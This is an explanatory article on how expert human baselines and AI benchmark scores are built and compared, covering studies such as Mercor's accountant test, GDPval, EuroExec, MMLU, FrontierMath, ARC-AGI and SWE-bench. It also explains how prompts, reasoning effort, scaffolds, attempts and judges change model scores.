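In Mercor's study of accountants, the scoring rule was responsible for much of the reduction in scores, in addition to restrictions on tools and colleagues. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from its own benchmark. Each task imitates closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountant searches the company's files for the right numbers, does the calculations and delivers a table of results.

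The accountants' scores averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Each attempt took it less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

Licensed professionals scored 37% on their own kind of work, and the way the tasks were built helps explain why. Mercor originally designed them to defeat AI models, so they contain requirements that are realistic but hard to spot, and these build on one another. If a task asks for ten figures, and eight of them depend on one number hidden in a file, an accountant who misses that number but does everything else correctly scores 20%. A supervisor reviewing the same work would find one mistake, which might take a few minutes to correct.

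The people who wrote the tasks expected low scores, predicting 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. Mercor calls its participants junior, and they scored slightly above the junior prediction. But they averaged five and a half years of experience, which some employers might call mid-level, and they scored far below the mid-level prediction.

The accountants also lacked the coworkers to ask and the previous knowledge of the company that someone doing this job would normally have. Barton acknowledges that this made the tasks harder, and adds that the tasks happened to test what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out skills such as dealing with clients.

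Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read these results, because it recruits professionals for paid work and sells data to businesses. In the post, Barton argues that good benchmark tasks can now take many experts tens of hours to build, which is the kind of work Mercor organizes. This isn't a reason to think the scores are wrong, and the post includes most of the facts that weaken its headline, "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". But Mercor wrote the tasks, chose the accountants and set the scoring rule, and a different choice at any of these steps could have changed the 37% figure substantially.

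The models' scores are harder to dispute than the accountants'. In Barton's chart, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and the latest models scored at or near 100%. Even if more lenient marking had doubled the accountants' average, Claude Opus 5 would still be well ahead on these four tasks.

### GDPval and the meaning of "wins or ties"

Much professional work has no single correct answer, so it can't simply be marked right or wrong. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, professionals judge which of two pieces of work is better. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew the tasks in *GDPval* from the work of people in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. They released 220 of the tasks publicly, including one in which an accountant has to prepare a profit-and-loss report for a music tour.

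In this design, a professional writes a task based on real work and supplies a finished version. A model receives the instructions and files and produces its own version. Another professional in the same occupation then compares the two without knowing which came from the model, and chooses one or declares a tie.

This gives the human experts some advantages that Microsoft's physicians and Mercor's accountants lacked. The expert's occupation always matches the task, and the person who wrote the task knows things about it that the instructions may leave out. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when given more context, which suggests that missing background had lowered their performance.

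"GDPval: Evaluating AI Model Performance on Real-World Economically Valuable Tasks" concluded in 2025 that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work, and that performance was improving roughly linearly over time. More reasoning effort and better scaffolds also improved the models' results.

GDPval's usual measure is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties. A model can score above 50% on this measure and still lose more often than it wins, because ties count for both sides. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs, prefer the model's work in 35 and the professional's in 45, and call the other 20 ties. The model's win-or-tie rate is 55%, and the professionals' rate is 65%. The two sides are even when each has a rate of 50% plus half the share of ties, which is 60% in this example.

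Unlike accuracy, a win-or-tie rate also doesn't measure how often a model's work is good enough to use. A model with 55% accuracy on GPQA Diamond answered 45% of the questions incorrectly, but one with a 55% win-or-tie rate may have produced usable work on nearly every task or on very few, since judges only say which version is better. A loss might mean an ugly layout or a mistake that would have cost the client a lot of money. Even a rate of 100% would not show that the model's work was free of errors.

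The choice of judges also matters. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, reuses GDPval's tasks but replaces the human judges with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The procedure is otherwise careful. The researchers don't tell the AI judge which version is the professional's, and they balance the order in which the two appear. They also compared three AI judges and found that any two agreed 72% to 77% of the time, but this doesn't measure how often a human accountant would agree with them. A GDPval figure from an AI judge and one from professionals are therefore different measurements, even when both are called a "win-tie rate".

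### EuroExec, where the experts came out ahead

In August 2026, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues at Sovrano AI published *EuroExec*, a comparison in which human experts easily beat AI models. They recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, after checking their CVs and interviewing them. These experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, in finance, marketing, business and product management. A question might depend on a local rule, such as having to consult a works council (a body that represents employees) before a decision about staff in Germany.

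For each question, the author also wrote a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should contain. Two experts in the field then graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. They marked it against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities such as reasoning and communication, and ranked it against the other answers. An answer "solved" the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the general qualities.

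The best of the six models, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions, and the weakest, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%. The experts' own answers were correct for 92.4%. Arnal and colleagues concluded that the models were well below the professional standard for this work.

The experts' lead over Fable 5 is real, but the way they were tested probably makes it look larger than it is. Only 33 of the 413 questions have human answers, and the person who wrote each answer had also written the question and its checklist. Unsurprisingly, the experts met 94.9% of the checklist items, compared with 61.9% for Fable 5. On the five general qualities, which the question's author did not choose, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14, so most of the experts' lead comes from the checklists they wrote themselves.

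The choice of questions also worked against the models, because each question had to be difficult for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with no similar requirement for humans. If Haiku met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the author had to rewrite the question or the checklist and try again. This took about 30 attempts on average.

There is still good evidence that the experts' answers were better. Graders who didn't know who wrote each answer ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time, which an author's private checklist can't fully explain. The 33 questions don't seem to have been unusually hard for the models either. On a set of 32 questions with expert answers, Fable 5's average score for the general qualities was almost the same as on the full benchmark.

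The graders often disagreed. Arnal and colleagues measured how closely two experts' rankings of the same answers matched, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the grading method. With 413 questions and more than 4,000 hours of grading, these disagreements largely average out, and the overall order of the models is clear. The disagreements matter more for a single answer, where a different pair of graders could easily have reached a different verdict.

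An AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. It also exaggerated the differences between models, giving Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where they gave 3.04. A study that relied on this judge would have put the best model above the experts' own 4.33.

EuroExec and Mercor's study both used tasks that had been made harder for AI models, but humans scored 92% on EuroExec and 37% in Mercor's study. The two scores measure different things, and EuroExec's experts were also answering questions they had written themselves, whereas Mercor's accountants were seeing someone else's traps for the first time. EuroExec had at least ten experts in each of its four fields, so they could have answered one another's questions. The human score would then have been produced in much the same way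 as the models' scores.

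## Which human number stands for "experts": average, best, pooled or estimated

After testing a group of experts, researchers have to turn many people's answers into one number. They can do this in several ways, and the results can differ from each other by more than the gap between the experts and the model. Some well-known baselines don't come from a test of experts at all.

### Four baselines from one set of answers

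Suppose five experts answer the same five questions:

| Expert | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| C | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| D | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| E | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 40% |

The average score is 56%, and the best expert scored 80%. If the experts who missed a question all chose the same wrong answer, a majority vote gets the first three questions right and scores 60%. At least one expert solved each question, so the pooled score is 100%. A model that scores 60% beats the average expert, ties with the majority vote, and loses to the best expert and the pool.

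The best expert's score is partly luck, because chance will put someone on top even when all the experts are equally good. If five experts would each get 65% in the long run and each answers 20 questions, the top score will average about 77%. Testing more experts raises this average further.

Pooled scores have a worse version of this problem, since adding a person can raise the score but never lower it. If five people guess at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one of them will be right about 76% of the time. Pooling is therefore informative only when lucky guesses are rare.

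The choice between the average and the best score matters little when people perform alike. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark about social situations in videos, five annotators answered the same 300 questions and scored between 84.3% and 86.7%, with the best 1.4 points above the average. Professionals vary much more on hard tasks. The physicians in Microsoft's study averaged 20% on the journal cases and the best got 41%, so a model that scored 30% would have been above the average but below the best.

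*Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy prompts, shows the same effect with current models. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each prompt without tools. On the 136 prompts in the final benchmark, individual answers were right 90.8% of the time. But on each prompt, at least three of the four people were right, so a majority vote would have scored 100%. The best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, which is above the individual average but below the majority vote.

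The 100% figure was guaranteed because Kelly and colleagues had removed every prompt that fewer than three people solved. Individual accuracy on the 315 prompts they started with was 80.3%.

### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics questions from Epoch AI. In spring 2025 it had 300, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to problems that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. To get a human baseline, Epoch AI held a contest near Boston on 30 March 2025. Its call for participants, *FrontierMath competition*, offered everyone $150 and advertised a $10,000 prize pool.

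About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. They were undergraduates with outstanding competition records and specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards a PhD. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions. Participants could search the web and write code but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

Epoch AI chose questions to suit the human participants, with seven general ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt and sixteen advanced ones in four fields that the specialists knew. It wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, and the full benchmark covers more fields than any one mathematician can follow. Epoch AI thought models were very likely already ahead of people on the full benchmark, where breadth counts.

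The opponent was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting. Epoch AI also adjusted the results to estimate scores on the full benchmark:

| | Questions solved, of 23 | Competition score | Adjusted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest team | 3 | 13% | not given |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% | about 37% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% | not given |
| All teams pooled | 8 | 35% | 52% |

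o4-mini beat the average team by about half a question and lost to the best team by one. Epoch AI reasonably called this roughly level. The pooled score is much higher, but comparing it with o4-mini's score gives people eight tries at each question and the model one. A fair comparison would also give o4-mini eight tries, but Epoch AI didn't report such a score.

The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI concluded that the right figure for these 23 questions was between 20% and 30%. More time might have raised it, since the teams had less than 12 minutes per question, or just under an hour of one person's time if the members split up the work. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem.

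The adjustment is less convincing. Research-level questions made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the full benchmark, while graduate-level questions made up 13% of the competition and 40% of the benchmark. Epoch AI therefore calculated a score for each level of difficulty and weighted it by that level's share of the benchmark. Because the competition had only three graduate-level questions, each one counts for about 13 percentage points of the adjusted score, compared with 2.5 for each of the sixteen research-level questions.

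When Epoch AI checked the method on o4-mini, the adjustment predicted a score of about 37% on the full benchmark, but the model had actually scored 19%. Epoch AI suspects that the competition's easier questions were unusually easy for their level. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor, the average team would get about 15% on the full benchmark and the pool about 27%.

Epoch AI still described 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath, but its own check is a good reason to doubt that range. The unadjusted scores are more trustworthy because the teams and the model answered the same questions, although 23 questions are too few to rank competitors this close.

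### MMLU's estimated experts

For some benchmarks, the expert baseline is an estimate. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for real exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) estimates expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, but no group of experts had taken the test.

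"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates expert accuracy from real exams, using the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile. For the American medical licensing exams, this was around 87%. Where no such figure was available, the paper uses "an educated guess". The only measured human score it reports is 34.5%, from crowdworkers without special training.

The 89.8% therefore describes an imaginary person who would be among the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects at once. A real doctor would probably score far lower on the whole test. Even in medicine, the figure describes a very strong exam candidate rather than a typical one.

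In December 2023 Google used this estimate to announce that Gemini Ultra, with a score of 90.0%, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023, *Introducing Gemini*). Google's product page showed the score beside a "Human expert" figure of 89.8%. The technical report, *Gemini* (Google, 2023), used the slightly milder phrase "human-expert performance".

The lead was 0.2 percentage points, or about 28 of the test's 14,079 scored questions. An estimate that includes guesses can't support such a fine distinction. If all 57 subjects count equally, raising the guess for one subject by 12 points would have put the experts ahead. Google also ran the test in a new way that let the model reason more carefully about difficult questions.

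Gemini Ultra was not necessarily worse than experts. It would probably have outscored any one person who took the tests in all 57 subjects, and so would GPT-4, which had earlier scored 86.4%. The 89.8% figure can't show whether Gemini Ultra outscored specialists in their own subjects, because nobody tested the specialists.

Using real people's scores from another source avoids guesswork, but it may be unclear who those people are. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tests models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Its human baseline of 87.7% comes from the records of a training website. The learners ranged from newcomers to experienced practitioners, and they took the tests straight after studying the material. According to the paper, the baseline therefore reflects a mixed population rather than a defined level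 of competence.

### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

A percentile gives a model's rank among people, so it depends on who is in the group. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400.

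Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the top 10% figure. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the figure. An early draft by the researchers who ran the simulated exam cited a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The most likely candidate is a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

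Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and changed the comparison group:

| People GPT-4 is compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
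| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the other two, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time candidates from official data, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4. That includes the 31% who score below 270, the most common pass mark, and so fail. The other 31% pass with a lower score than GPT-4's, and they make up 45% of the 69% who pass. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which one of its tables lists for a score of 300.

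According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion. They had mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, and their paper mainly compared GPT-4's score with the average candidate's. Martínez reproduced their multiple-choice result, with 75.6% of questions correct against their 75.7%, but questioned the essay marks because the graders hadn't followed the official procedure.

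Martínez is right that a February chart is a poor basis for a claim about test-takers in general. July or first-time candidates match OpenAI's wording better. For a comparison with lawyers, Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring the people who pass. They are a closer match for lawyers, but they are recent students tested when they were best prepared. Lawyers who have practised for ten years might do worse on the exam and still be much better lawyers.

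### ARC-AGI and the 100% human score

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that test how well people and AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Its human baseline is a clear example of a pooled score, although it comes from members of the public, not experts. The current version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal.

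The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested 486 people on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The final benchmark has 135 games. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a similar rule for the previous version, whose makers removed tasks that fewer than two people had solved.

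The paper on the current version reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The 100% means that at least two people out of ten solved each game. If exactly two had solved each one, the reported figure would still be 100%, but the average person would have solved only 20% of the games. The real average is higher, because six or more people solved many of the games.

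The AI score isn't a share of games solved either. For each level that a model completes, it gets

(human actions ÷ model actions)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. The human number is the median among the people who completed that level, rounded towards the slower player when there is an even number of them. People who gave up don't count. A model that takes twice as many moves as this median player gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Beyond that, the foundation stops the run.

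A person would therefore need more than average ability to score 100% on the scale used for models, because they would have to finish every level of every game about as efficiently as the typical successful player. The figures of 100% and under 1% come from two different measures.

The gap in March was still far too large to be a product of the scoring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Any level finished within the limit earns at least 4%, so the levels the model completed made up at most about an eighth of the total weight. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that comparison.

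The choice of human number matters more as models score higher. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which is below the 100% that a human panel scores by design but could well be above what one person would score alone.

### The missing expert score for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, compared with 48.4% for the best model at the time. The article gives no source for the 90%, which doesn't seem to come from a published test.

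*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports no score for human experts, and its results table lists only models. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and people with graduate degrees reviewed them. The reviewers weren't expected to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, so their approval of a question doesn't mean they could answer it. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), also gives model scores but no expert score.

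The closest thing to an expert score in the *Nature* paper is a disagreement rate. Students from top American universities worked through samples of 200 questions, and the organizers discussed disputed answers with them and with the questions' authors. The final estimate was that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. If the experts were right each time, someone who answered every question correctly would score only about 85%. This makes a measured score of 90% harder to believe, though not impossible.

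The 90% may be MMLU's 89.8% misremembered, or someone may have assumed it because experts wrote the questions, but both explanations are guesses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports scores on the exam's questions for two groups of novices, which can't be used as expert scores.

Both papers on the exam describe the models' low scores as evidence of a gap between AI and the "expert human frontier". That was a sensible guess when the best models scored below 10%, since each question had at least one author who presumably knew the answer. But pooling the authors favors the humans even more than pooling the FrontierMath teams does, because each author also chose the question. Without a test of other specialists, nobody knows what score a model would need to outperform experts on this exam.

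### Which number to use

For a claim that a model is better than "an expert", the right comparison for the model's pass@1 is the average of individual experts' scores, with each expert working in their own field. When a few experts score extremely high or low, the median better represents a typical expert.

The best expert's score matters to someone who could hire that expert. To reduce the role of luck, researchers should identify the best expert on one set of questions and measure that expert on another. A majority vote is the right baseline for work that panels already do, such as reviewing a difficult diagnosis, and there it is fair to let the model vote too.

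A pooled score shows whether people can solve a problem at all, which helps benchmark makers check that their questions are answerable. It is a fair baseline for a model only if the model gets as many attempts as there were people. A percentile gives a rank within a group, so the group must be named. An estimate like MMLU's can serve as a rough target, but it is too imprecise to show whether a model scoring within a few points of it has surpassed the experts.

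*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends using the same metrics and methods of analysis for people and models wherever possible. Its sample text gives the experts' average and adds that experts did better in their own specialties. Researchers could also publish every expert's answer to every question, so that readers can calculate whichever baseline they need.

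## How a model's score is produced, and why it varies

Testing a model is cheaper than testing experts, but it involves just as many choices. The tester decides how to word the question, how long the model may think, which tools it gets, how many attempts it makes and who marks the result. Scores are often published without some of these details, and several of these choices can change a score by more than ten points.

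### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks to run, since the tester's software only has to send the model each question and look for the letter of its answer in the reply.

There is still no standard way to do this. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI compared how four widely used software libraries run the test:

| Library | Instructions in the prompt | Default temperature |
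|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Think step by step | 0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step, and put the letter on the last line in a set format | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as a letter | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Put the letter on the last line in a set format | 0.5 |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. A language model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, so the same question can lead to different answers.

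Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with different prompts and temperatures. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 of the test's 198 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores also varied within this range when the setup stayed the same. The wording of the prompt therefore seems to matter little for a modern reasoning model on a test like this, although 198 questions are too few to detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

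Older models may have been more sensitive to the setup. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's benchmarking hub lists an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but couldn't tell which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

The scoring software can also fail to find the letter a model chose. On Epoch AI's hub, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They often failed to write their answer in the required form, so the software gave them no points for those questions, whereas a human examiner would accept "I think it's C" from an expert.

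### Thinking time and the two scores for GPT-5.1

Most reasoning models let the user choose how much the model thinks before answering. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes this as a budget, which users can set to any number of tokens up to 128,000. OpenAI instead offers a few named levels of "reasoning effort."

This setting explains why GPT-5.1 scored only 65.2% on GPQA Diamond in the Inspect Evals run of December 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) had reported 88.1%, above all the published expert figures. That score appears in a column marked "high", with a note that the model had no tools.

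GPT-5.1 doesn't think at length unless the user asks it to. The release post and the model's documentation page, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*, both give "none" as the default level of reasoning effort. Inspect Evals doesn't state which level its run used, but the commands on its page never set one, and there are two other signs that the model was running on the default:

- GPT-5.1 finished the 198 questions in 2 minutes and 6 seconds, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%.
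- OpenAI's table of results for GPT-5 lists GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning training, at 66.3%, which is almost the same as 65.2%.

The same thing probably happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 71.7% in under five minutes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the earlier Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored 74.9% and 70.0% on this test without extended thinking.

The 65.2% is probably an accurate score for GPT-5.1 without reasoning, which is roughly what customers get by default. It is misleading as a score for GPT-5.1 in general, or when set beside Gemini 3 Pro's 92.9% in the same table. A comparison with experts who could spend half an hour on a question should use the model with reasoning turned on.

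More thinking raises scores much more on some tasks than on others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google DeepMind test of easy prompts, Kelly and colleagues ran models at several levels of effort and measured how often a model got all 16 attempts right across four versions of a task. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did this 97.5% of the time at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. On picture-based tasks, its rate fell only from 69.9% at high effort to 66.8% at low effort.

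Developers can also choose the setting after seeing the results, which few people taking an exam can do. For Claude 4, Anthropic published the higher of two scores for each benchmark, one with extended thinking and one without. It disclosed this in an appendix and listed the mode used for each score, so a careful reader can take it into account.

### o1's three scores on one exam

OpenAI gave three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, the high-school mathematics exam. All three are for the same model and the same questions:

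| Method | Score | Average out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per question | 74% | 11.1 |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 83% | 12.5 |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a scoring function | 93% | 13.9 |

For the last score, o1 answered each question 1,000 times. OpenAI then ranked the attempts with a scoring function it had trained to judge answers, and counted the top one as o1's answer.

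OpenAI's post opens by claiming that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on this exam. OpenAI based this claim on the third method's score of 13.9, which it compared with the students' results. The post gives no rank for the score of 11.1, and its appendix lists the first two scores but not the third.

A student sits the exam once and hands in one answer per question without seeing the answer key. All three methods are fair in that each also produces a single final answer to every question and chooses it without using the key.

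o1's 74% score, which allows one attempt per problem, is the closest match to a student sitting the exam once. In one long piece of reasoning, o1 can already do what a student does on scratch paper, such as trying a second approach or checking a result. The 74% is averaged over many runs, but the average is still the score we would expect from a single run. The score based on 1,000 attempts is less comparable, because a student cannot make 999 further attempts and have a trained judge choose among them.

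The 93% is the score of a system made of o1, a scoring function and a great deal of computing, so anyone citing it as a result for "o1" should mention the other parts. There is still a good argument for publishing it. A computer can run 1,000 attempts in parallel, and someone who only needs the right answer in time may be happy to pay for them.

Competition rules can set how many answers a model may submit. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and used a selection strategy to choose which 50 to submit. Submitting 50 at random would have earned about 156 points.

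When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold. Only the score of 213 can be compared with the human contestants' scores, since no contestant had 10,000 submissions.

Models often score higher when given extra attempts. Google DeepMind's May 2025 results table for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists single and multiple attempts separately, and xAI's Grok 3 rises from 77.3% with a single attempt to 93.3% with multiple attempts on the 2025 AIME. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 84.8% on GPQA Diamond with multiple attempts but 78.2% with one, and the lower figure is below the expert validators' score.

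Testers can also calculate several scores from one set of answers. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every prompt six times. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time. From the same answers, they calculated that it would get at least one of four attempts right on 83.6% of prompts, and all four right on 52.6%. The people in the study answered each prompt once, so 68.7% is the fair comparison with their scores. The model could score 83.6% only if someone who knew the answer picked out the correct attempt.

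A label such as "8 runs" can refer to two different scoring methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports pass@8 on a physics benchmark, which normally means that a question counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right. This can raise the score above the single-attempt level but can't lower it. For the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, the paper reports the average of eight runs, which leaves the score at the single-attempt level.

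### Scaffolds, tools and providers

Setup matters more when the model has to do a job instead of answering a question. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most quoted test of AI programming, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a user's report of a fault, and has to change the code to fix it. The tester then runs a set of automatic tests, and the problem counts as solved if they all pass.

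A model can't open files or run programs by itself, so it works inside a scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple one. The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result and then selects its next action. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human solution, so the model can't look it up. It also limits the total number of tokens, but models rarely reach the limit.

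According to Epoch AI's newsletter, changing the scaffold alone moved scores on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI writes that the choice of scaffold has the largest effect on this kind of test, especially for weaker models.

An earlier Epoch AI report, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gives a more extreme case. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek R1, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. They found that some models often failed to use the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold correctly, which ended the attempt. Developers train their models to work with particular tools, so a low score may mean that a model can't fix the fault or only that it is unfamiliar with the tools.

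The provider is the company whose computers run the model. Many companies host models that are free to download, and Epoch AI found that the same model scored differently depending on the provider. Some providers cut replies off early or returned nothing, and others refused requests that came too quickly. In one case the reasoning effort setting never reached Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

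Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers in order to compare the hosts. It normally fixes them before publishing a score, but a less careful tester might not notice them. The errors affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem because people most want independent scores in the days after a release.

Even the format of the requests can affect the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between scores from its own interface and from the standard one most testers use. The test was tau-bench, in which the model has to help a simulated user.

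### Marking, refusals and substitute models

When answers are too varied for a script to mark, testers often use another language model as the judge. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 include a benchmark called MultiChallenge, whose standard judge is GPT-4o. OpenAI found that GPT-4o often marked answers wrongly and replaced it with o3-mini. The change probably made OpenAI's scores more accurate, but they are no longer comparable with scores from the original judge.

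Automatic tests are stricter than an AI judge in some ways and more lenient in others. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, who decide which changes go into those projects, to review AI-written fixes. As the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) indicates, they would have rejected many fixes that passed the tests. A test score therefore doesn't measure the share of faults that a model fixes to a professional standard.

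In 2026 testers also had to decide how to score questions that a model declines to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that block many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A tester can count a blocked question as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI did both. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when blocked questions went to Opus 4.8 and 55.56% when they counted as failures. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

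Neither figure shows how well Fable 5 itself would do on the blocked questions. The higher one is close to the score a customer would get with the substitute switched on. The lower one treats a refusal as an inability to answer, which is probably wrong for a model this strong.

R&D World (2026) reports a rare direct measurement of how much the filters lower a score. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 scored lower because Opus 4.8 took over some of its tasks partway through.

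A developer can also change a model's filters after release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later brought it back under the same name with a new cybersecurity filter. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about ten points lower than in June.

Independent evaluators can disagree even when their main settings match. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 91.4% for the next version, Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02%, or 79.03% if tasks that needed a substitute model count as failures. Both evaluators ran the model at maximum effort and allowed substitutes, so the six-point gap between 91.4% and 85.02% must come from some other difference in setup or from chance.

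### How developers changed their methods between releases

A developer usually presents a new model's score next to its predecessor's. The comparison works only if the method stayed the same, and on SWE-bench Verified it often didn't:

| Model | Problems used | What the developer disclosed or changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Three tools, including one for planning | 62.3%, or about 70% with a custom scaffold |
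| Claude Opus 4 | 500 | Two tools, no extended thinking | 72.5%, or 79.4% with several attempts |
| OpenAI o3 | 477 | Not given the extra prompt used for GPT-5 | 69.1% |
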